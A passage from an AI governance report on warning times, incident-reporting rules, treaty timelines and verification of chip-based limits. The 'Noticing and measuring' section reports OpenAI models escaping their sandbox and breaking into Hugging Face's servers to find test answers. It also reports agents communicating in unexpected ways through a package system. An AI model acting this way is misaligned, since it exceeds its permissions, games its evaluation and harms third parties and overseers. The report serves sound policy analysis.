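With the same computing power, tripling the speed of research therefore takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest discoveries come first, but calls it very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. If better models speed up research further and the effect compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year, according to a simple extrapolation.

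Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a shortage of it could stop progress from accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but that computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research earlier, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating.

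### Smooth trends and sudden jumps

People disagree about how much warning AI developments give partly because they disagree about whether progress is smooth. Those who think it is can point out that the length of tasks AI can do has been growing exponentially for years. In 2025, public information was enough to see that models would eventually hack for hours without help. On this view, governments have had years of general notice, which is enough to start a slow response such as a treaty or a new agency. Even an acceleration is manageable if it shows up in the data early enough for forecasters to revise their forecasts.

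Other people think there is little warning when it is most needed. The cyber forecasts were off by more than a year, and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, before both Astra models solved it in every completed run. A sudden jump in capability also removes warning time that later measurements cannot restore. Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a model that scores seven points above the trend arrives six months early.

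Unreleased models make this worse for everyone outside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The data from Anthropic's internal models do not fit that explanation. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the points quite well, so the data may contain both a jump and an acceleration. People who had only the public models could not have known about the possible acceleration until METR published.

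AISI found that capabilities can improve without a new model release. A later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's older simulated networks. The version AISI had tested before had not completed both.

A company's internal models can also cross its own warning threshold before outsiders hear of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, so a government that relied on it would have lost nearly four months of warning.

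Past data cannot settle the disagreement, but the two sides' arguments apply to different kinds of warning. Smooth trends have been fairly good at showing that a capability is coming but poor at showing when. They therefore justify doing work that would be useful whenever the capability arrives, but not waiting until a deadline is close.

Some forecasters expect much slower change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. If he is right, there is time for most of the slow responses. But Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. On his figures, a response that had to be working before such AI arrived, and that took three years from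 the debate, would have about a one in five chance of being late.

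## From first signal to a decision to act

Before anyone can start building a response, someone has to notice the signal, measure it, report it, work out what it means, believe it and bring it to a person with the authority to act. These steps make up diagnosis (D) and agreement (A) in the formula. The main AI reporting rules set deadlines for companies to report, but none for officials to interpret a report or decide how to respond.

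### Noticing and measuring

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. The models broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the main steps:

- 11 July: the models break in.
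- 13 July: Hugging Face shuts them out.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, still not knowing who is behind it.
- 21 July: OpenAI confirms that the intruders were its own models.

The public explanation came ten days after the break-in. Hugging Face had evidence of the damage and could see that an AI system was responsible, but OpenAI had the models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible.

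There may have been earlier signs. According to a technical report by OpenAI, AI agents in May used Artifactory, a system for storing software packages, to communicate with one another in unexpected ways. In early July, agents compromised the same system and caused an outage. OpenAI's staff may not have understood the May behaviour until later, but if they had understood it at the time, they would have had about two months' warning of the outage. OpenAI also disclosed that one of the models had escaped from sandboxes during other tests, but did not say when (Fortune, 2026).

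Confirming that an AI system has a dangerous capability can take longer than confirming a break-in, because there is no victim to report it. For example, METR took eleven weeks to assess the pace of progress at Anthropic.

### Deadlines for reporting

California, New York and the European Union have each set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets the deadlines under New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same threshold. Developers will report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the EU's deadlines and is part of a voluntary code of practice that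 companies can use to comply with the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, for companies that sign |
| Deadline for a first report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | becomes aware of its model's involvement |

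In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Under the EU code, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident.

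None of these reporting periods starts while the developer is unaware of the problem. If a company takes six weeks to discover an incident, California may not receive a report for eight. New York's wording makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by keeping an internal investigation open, since a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72 hours.

### What companies need not report

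The two state laws define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. The definition, which for New York is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
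- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. The theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable in itself, although it could be the most useful warning a government gets. IFP, an American think tank, concludes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. The incident looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, which would have given OpenAI five days to report it after learning that its models were involved.

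*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm but did not. The EU code calls these "near misses", but they do not trigger any of its reporting deadlines. Companies include patterns of near misses only when they report on a serious incident.

A new capability does not count as an incident, and the rules are weakest for models that a company uses only internally. California and New York both require developers to publish a report when they deploy a new model, but neither state counts internal use as deployment. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer chooses in California and the state must agree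 to in New York. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by more than half between quarterly summaries.

The public learns even less. California will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents once a year from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025), and New York will do the same from 2028.

The EU code requires a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market, so it too can leave a long period when only the company knows what a model can do. But signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. If they make these estimates honestly and update them often, officials could get a warning before such a model exists.

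Replacing California's 15-day reporting deadline with New York's 72-hour one would save 12 days. Requiring companies to report a dangerous capability when they first measure it could save months. According to IFP, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would cover internal models that show, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research. Earlier reporting would also produce more reports about capabilities that turn out not to matter, and someone in government would have to read them all.

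### Interpreting the report

Officials in California and New York must review the reports they receive from developers and may pass them to other parts of government, but neither state's law sets a deadline for this. The reports California receives are also exempt from its public records law, so outsiders cannot easily find out how long a review takes.

The European Commission's AI Office receives the reports. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned in July 2025 that the office's staff were excellent but too few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development. They recommended a foresight unit and a safety team of 100. A later report by the think tank Pour Demain, described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose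 AI.

Legal powers do not remove this bottleneck, because the European Commission's staff still have to recognise which model to ask about. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and require companies to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### How Britain used its warning of COVID-19

Nobody has published a complete record of an AI warning passing through a government, but the first months of COVID-19 show where the time can go. Britain's decision to lock down came 83 days after the first international signal:

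- 31 December 2019: The World Health Organization (WHO) picks up a public notice from Wuhan, in China, about pneumonia of unknown cause.
- 11 January 2020: Chinese scientists publish the genome of a new coronavirus.
- 20 January: China confirms that the virus is spreading between people.
- 22–23 January: The WHO's emergency committee meets and cannot agree on whether this is an international emergency.
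- 30 January: The WHO declares an international emergency, its highest formal alarm.
- 31 January: Britain confirms its first cases.
- 2 March: Prime Minister Boris Johnson chairs the government's emergency committee on the virus for the first time.
- 16 March: The government advises people to avoid non-essential contact.
- 23 March: Johnson orders a lockdown.

Some of the delay came before or during the first steps. Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, privately warned colleagues on 30 December, and the police reprimanded him four days later for spreading rumours. In 2021, an independent panel that reviewed the international response concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the declaration.

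But 53 of the 83 days came after the declaration. By then the British government had the genome and confirmation that the virus spread between people. It had a test, and it used some of the time to trace contacts and prepare hospitals. A lockdown on 30 January would have been very hard to justify, with no confirmed cases in the country. The last week of delay is harder to defend. Britain's public inquiry reported in 2025 that a lockdown on 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. That is a modelled estimate, but infections were doubling every few days, so each week of delay greatly increased the number of people infected.

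### Exchanging plans before a crisis

The WHO's member states had agreed on how to raise the alarm, but much less on what each would do in response. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2026 conference paper by Mengesha, finds a similar gap in AI developers' policies. These policies specify which capabilities require a company to test further, add safeguards or hold back a model. They focus on preventing harm and include little about how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed. These organisations might first discuss a joint response during a crisis, without knowing how the others would decide.

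Mengesha describes ambiguous cases, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but cannot improve itself. In that case, a cloud provider might plan to shut down the affected computers once the government tells it to, while the government plans to give the order once the provider confirms the danger. Each plan looks reasonable on its own, but together they would delay the shutdown, and neither organisation would notice the problem until a real incident.

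Mengesha proposes that organisations exchange "if-then" plans in advance. A public authority would keep a registry of scenarios, and each organisation would file the threshold at which it would act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and the organisations would rehearse them. Sensitive plans could stay confidential. The exchange could begin within one country or between two allies, since Mengesha considers a global arrangement unrealistic for now.

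Companies have reason to resist, because a published threshold limits their freedom to decide later and most of the benefits of being prepared go to others. Mengesha also accepts that the scenarios may be the wrong ones and that having plans on file may create false confidence. The paper does not measure how much time an exchange would save. An exchange would probably shorten A more than D, because organisations can settle in advance who acts and in what order, but they still have to establish what has happened.

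### Whether repeated alarms make people less ready

Officials who have heard many warnings may stop believing them. Mengesha notes that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. The best statistical evidence comes from tornado warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent.

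Other researchers have not found the effect. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took shelter, and residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Surveys record what people say they do, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted casualties. But casualties can differ between places for reasons other than disbelief in warnings.

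Both studies are about the public. Officials have more information and more time, but they can lose their reputations by overreacting. COVID-19 was the sixth international emergency the WHO had declared since 2009. The first declaration, for swine flu, brought accusations that the WHO had exaggerated the danger, and none of the first five had led to a lockdown in Britain. This history may have made the sixth easier to discount, though its effect is hard to separate from the other reasons for delay.

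In East Asia, earlier deadly outbreaks seem to have made officials respond faster to COVID-19. Taiwan, which SARS had hit badly in 2003, began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day the WHO picked up the first notice of the outbreak. South Korea had changed its rules on emergency approval of tests after a MERS outbreak in 2015, and it approved its first commercial COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, about two weeks after its first case.

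Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin offer a possible explanation in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012). In their experiments, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to protect themselves. Officials could read the Hugging Face incident either way, because the company shut the intruders out within two days but needed OpenAI to tell it what they were.

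## How long laws, institutions and treaties take

A government that decides to act on a warning usually needs a law, a new organisation or an agreement with other governments. People often confuse three important dates in this process. Adoption is when legislators pass a law or governments sign a treaty. Entry into force is when the text becomes legally binding. Operation is when people have to change their behaviour to comply, or when inspectors can start work. The response time lasts at least until operation, which can come years after adoption.

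The times in the table start at the first formal proposal or negotiating session, so they leave out most of the time people took to notice a problem and argue about what it meant.

| Response | Formal start | Adopted or opened for signature | In force | Operating | Start to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
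| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | December 2027 (planned) | 6 years 7 months |
| EU law postponing the high-risk rules | November 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| California: SB 1047, then SB 53 | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| UK AI Safety Institute | April 2023 | November 2023 | No law needed | May 2024 (first published tests) | 1 year 1 month |
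| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 1962 (first inspection) | More than 8 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | February 1972 (first inspection agreement) | 6 years 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 (first inspections) | 17 years 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | July 1989 (first limits) | 2 years 7 months |
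| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | September 2024 | Not by the end of 2025 | – | – |

The record looks worse when failures are included. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first and some have not. Talks on how to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention ran from 1995 to 2001 and produced no agreement.

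### Europe's wait for technical standards

After the European Commission proposed the AI Act, member states took until December 2022 to settle their own position, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. They reached a deal with the European Parliament a year later. Formal approval, signature and publication took nearly eight more months, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. Legislators gave companies two years to prepare, or three if the AI was part of a regulated product such as a lift. But the Act states the duties in general terms, and companies needed technical standards that spelled out what a proper risk assessment or quality management system looks like. A company that follows an officially recognised standard may presume it complies with the matching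 part of the law.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was in force, and wanted them by April 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, shows that the deadline moved to August 2026, the month the main high-risk rules were due to apply. It gives several reasons for the delay: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, the committee had to reach consensus among participants from more than 20 countries, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before.

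In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to save time by skipping the final formal vote if the public consultation on a draft went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says comments from the consultation will wait for the next version. The first standard, on quality management, came out in July 2026 and gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 41 months after the Commission's request and ten weeks after companies should have started using it. Standards on other subjects, including risk management and cybersecurity, were still to come.

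On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the deadline for high-risk AI systems. The postponement entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blame late standards and guidance, and member states that were late in setting up enforcement authorities. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

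Even if legislators had passed the Act six months sooner, companies would probably still have been waiting for the same committee to write the standards. The original plan gave companies 16 months between receiving the standards and having to comply. The new date gives them nearly 14 months from when the first standard takes legal effect, so the postponement roughly restores the preparation time they were promised. The EU could still have kept the original date, because the standards are voluntary and companies could have shown compliance in other ways, at a higher cost. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the duties on general-purpose models and the bans on certain uses of AI stayed in force.

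The postponement also shows that the EU can legislate in eight months. The Centre for Future Generations, which published *The closing window for AI governance*, had expected the Act to be difficult to amend. Amending it turned out to be fairly easy, at least for a change that businesses wanted and that had a fixed deadline. Legislators also used the amending law to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, so this quick route can add restrictions as well as relax them, but only where there is already a law to amend.

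### California's second attempt

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and, from 2026, to hire independent auditors every year. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He asked a group of experts to study the subject, and their final report came out in June 2025. He signed SB 1047's successor, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto, and the law took effect three months later.

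SB 53 follows the experts' advice to emphasise transparency, according to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025). It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets up the incident reports described earlier. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it. It omits the audits and the shutdown requirement that were in SB 1047. Illinois has since passed a law that requires independent audits from January 2028, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026). SB 1047 would have required them in California two years earlier.

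The veto therefore delayed the law by about a year, and the version that passed lacked some of the strongest provisions. Supporters of SB 53 can still argue that a narrower law with the governor's backing was worth the wait, and New York and Illinois have since passed related laws.

Enforcement takes time too. In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). California moved faster after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. It announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

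The lawsuit was filed on 15 November, almost four months after OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. It accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Filing within four months is quick for a case of this kind, but a contested lawsuit can then last for years.

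OpenAI had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Support from a former opponent can shorten the debate over a bill, but the wait before it takes effect is harder to shorten, since most California bills take effect in the January after the governor signs them.

### New institutions without new powers

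Britain's AI institute took less time to create than any of the laws in the table except the EU postponement. In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce with £100 million, and in June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI's original name). In May 2024 the institute published its first test results, on five language models.

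The institute could move quickly because ministers already had the money and authority to hire people, and they didn't need a new law or another country's consent. But without a new law, the institute started with no power to demand a model or stop a release, and it could test unreleased models only if their developers agreed.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made its first inspection more than eight years after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953. A small group of countries drafted its statute, a conference of 81 countries approved it in October 1956, and it entered into force in July 1957. The agency still had no agreed rules for inspections. Its board adopted the first set in 1961, for reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, and inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a small research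 reactor in Norway. Rules for larger reactors and for plants that process nuclear fuel came later in the decade.

The two cases are not fully comparable, because the British institute has never had the right to carry out inspections in a foreign country. The IAEA had its first staff and meetings less than four years after Eisenhower's speech. It then took longer to reach its first inspection than it had taken to set up.

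In its first months, a new body can hire experts, test models with permission, publish results and advise ministers, but legal powers generally come later. The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024, but the office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. During those 30 months, it could recruit staff and help companies write the code of practice.

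When an institution isn't established by law, the government can also change it easily, without new legislation. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements with the leading companies. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the White House forced out CAISI's new director in April 2026, four days into the job, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out a new executive order.

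The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China. Most people who know how to test a frontier model have no power to give orders, and the agencies that have that power lack testers. Britain had a similar gap, and its quick start supplied the expertise but not the authority.

### Why some treaties are faster

Governments negotiate a treaty and then wait for enough countries to ratify it. Either stage can be the longer one. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took nine months to negotiate and more than another 15 months to enter into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention took almost 13 years to negotiate and a little over another four years to enter into force.

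Having few parties helps most in the first stage. In November 1921 the United States convened the main naval powers in Washington, and five of them signed limits on their battleships less than three months later. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, attributes the timing to a change in incentives, since Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. Battleships were also easy to count. The treaty still did not enter into force until August 1923, 18 months after it was signed.

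The United States and the Soviet Union were the principal drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had many parties. Each put forward a text in 1965. They argued for two years, largely about whether NATO allies could share control of nuclear weapons, before submitting identical texts in August 1967. The UN General Assembly endorsed a revised version in June 1968. The ban on acquiring nuclear weapons became binding in March 1970, but countries still had to make individual agreements with the IAEA on inspections. The first of these, with Finland, took effect in February 1972.

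The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of quick environmental diplomacy, though how quick it was depends on the starting date. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. The first international limits took effect 15 years later. Governments used part of that time to fund research and to agree on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which set no limits but committed them to cooperate and gave them a procedure for adding protocols. By December 1986, negotiators could concentrate on how much to cut and when. Governments signed the protocol before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica.

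The protocol also made later responses faster. Its parties can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical already on the list, and the change binds all of them without a new round of ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment that countries must ratify. The parties did both at a meeting in London in June 1990. The tighter limits took effect in March 1991, 17 months before the amendment, which took effect in August 1992.

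The Chemical Weapons Convention was slow partly because governments wanted inspectors to be able to enter military sites and private chemical plants, and had to agree on what those inspectors could see. It also could not enter into force until 180 days after 65 countries had ratified it. But a preparatory commission spent the four years before entry into force hiring and training inspectors and writing their procedures, so inspections could begin in June 1997, about five weeks after the convention took effect. The IAEA had needed about five years to begin inspections after its statute took effect.

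The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, already had staff and procedures for writing treaties. Its negotiators, joined by the United States, Canada and Japan, needed just over two years to finish a convention on AI. They made agreement easier by keeping mainly to general principles, leaving out national security, and letting each country decide how to apply the convention to private companies. It needs only five ratifications to enter into force, including three by members of the Council of Europe. It still had not entered into force by the end of 2025, possibly because countries that have promised little see no hurry to ratify.

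An agreement to limit frontier AI would share the naval conference's main advantage, since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. It would lack most of the other advantages that earlier agreements had. AI capability is harder to measure than battleships are to count, there is no equivalent of the Vienna Convention that includes both countries, and most of the equipment for checking compliance has yet to be built.

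### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed when the American administration changed. The Asia Society thinks the talks were vulnerable because generalist diplomats ran them, without technical staff or a lasting institution to support them.

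President Donald Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 produced a new dialogue. Before the two sides met again in September, the Center for American Progress proposed five modest results, including an emergency line for AI incidents, a definition of a "genuine security threat" and a date for a working group meeting. It did not expect a treaty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American delegation, had just ruled out a pause, saying China would not join one.

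After the September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

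The Asia Society expected the process to take at least one to two years and to end in expert exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. Counting from the Beijing summit, that would be mid-2027 to mid-2028 at the earliest. The incident channel was in place much sooner, but neither government has said publicly what the other must do after receiving a call.

Smaller groups can act faster. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

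Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to organise most of the work.

### What a year allows

The UN's recent record suggests how much it can do in a year. In September 2024 its members agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI that gives advice and has no power over companies or governments. They took 11 months, until August 2025, to settle how the panel would work and how to choose its members.

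The fastest treaty in the table took 2 years 7 months from the start of negotiations to operation. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it would grow almost a hundredfold in that time and nearly sixfold in a single year. Even a treaty finished on Guterres's schedule would therefore have to work for models much more capable than those its negotiators had tested.

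A year is enough for some kinds of agreement:

- A political declaration needs no ratification, and governments can write one in a few months.
- A communications channel between two countries can be working within weeks. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and had it running by the end of August.
- A short treaty text on a narrow subject is possible if a few countries do most of the drafting. The Washington and Montreal negotiations both took less than a year.

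Independent oversight is the least plausible part of the proposal. No global inspectorate with a right of entry has been set up that quickly. An existing body could start sooner with voluntary tests, as the British institute did, but it would depend on the goodwill of the companies and countries it was meant to oversee.

Governments can sometimes avoid waiting for ratification by applying an agreement provisionally. Twenty-three countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in October 1947, about a year after drafting began, and some started applying it in January 1948. It remained provisional for 47 years. Provisional application works well for promises that a government can keep under its existing laws, such as many tariff cuts. It works less well where a country must first pass a law giving inspectors access to private data centres.

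Negotiators can also save time by postponing a difficult question. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed-term cap on the computing power used to train AI. During that term, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. Countries could then sign without first agreeing on what would make more powerful AI safe. However, developers who expected the cap to end could spend the period preparing for a rapid expansion.

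Leicht doubts that broad agreements can be negotiated in advance, because governments' views of AI change faster than treaties progress. In Leicht's account, the EU's AI Act began as a technical measure that few politicians cared about. By the end, heads of government saw it as economic policy, reopened earlier compromises and almost stopped it from passing. The Act still passed, which suggests that such shifts delay agreements more often than they end them, but the EU has voting rules and permanent institutions that a new treaty would lack. Leicht recommends preparing for narrow agreements that respond to specific events, and offers the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a model.

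Negotiators on that deal took almost 20 months to get from an interim agreement to the final text, and the main provisions took effect six months later. The interim agreement took effect much faster. Iran and six world powers signed it in November 2013, and by late January 2014 Iran had stopped its most sensitive uranium enrichment while the talks continued. IAEA inspectors were already working in the country, which helped.

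## How long verification and hardware controls take to build

IAEA inspectors were already working in Iran when the nuclear deal was signed, but no foreign inspectors work in American or Chinese AI companies. Most of the equipment for checking compliance with a US-China agreement to limit AI is also still experimental. Neither government is likely to accept limits that it cannot check, so an agreement could be ready to sign years before anyone could verify compliance.

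### What inspectors would have to check

Most proposals concentrate on AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large models, because chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divide the problem into four checks:

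- The company really did the work it declared, such as training a particular model with particular code and data.
- The declared work follows the rules. For example, the model passed a required safety test.
- Nobody used a known data centre for large projects that they did not declare.
- Nobody has a large hidden data centre, or a large number of chips scattered over many sites.

"Large" here means thousands of chips running for several months. A country that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as the weakest of them.

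Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks by itself. Three use hardware: network taps, analog sensors and security features in the chips. The other three use people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

### Security features inside the chips

A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of the chip's work, showing, for instance, which code and data produced a model. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. An inspector could use it to run a safety test on a company's model and receive only the result. AISI has piloted this with Anthropic.

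Some leading chips already have these features. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that this layer might be introduced quickly. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could break the current versions. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security chip, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of such technology. Chips are also harder to secure for verification than for ordinary commercial use, because their designer, manufacturer and owner might all be helping the government that wants to cheat.

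Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon once a chip has left the factory. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to Baker and colleagues. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

Waiting for better chips to replace the old ones is cheaper but slow. Harack and colleagues say that chips with new features would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. Suppose engineers take two years to design a secure chip and get it into production, every chip made after that is secure, and the world's AI computing power doubles each year. Secure chips would then supply half of the total three years after design work began, and seven-eighths after five. But the insecure eighth would still have four times as much computing power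 as the whole world had at the start. Inspectors would have to watch those older chips or see them destroyed.

### Taps and sensors outside the chips

Attaching devices to existing data centres avoids the wait for new chips. One such device is a network tap, which records the data that passes along a cable. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but manufacturers would first have to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. Taps at the edge of a data centre are easier to fit but reveal less.

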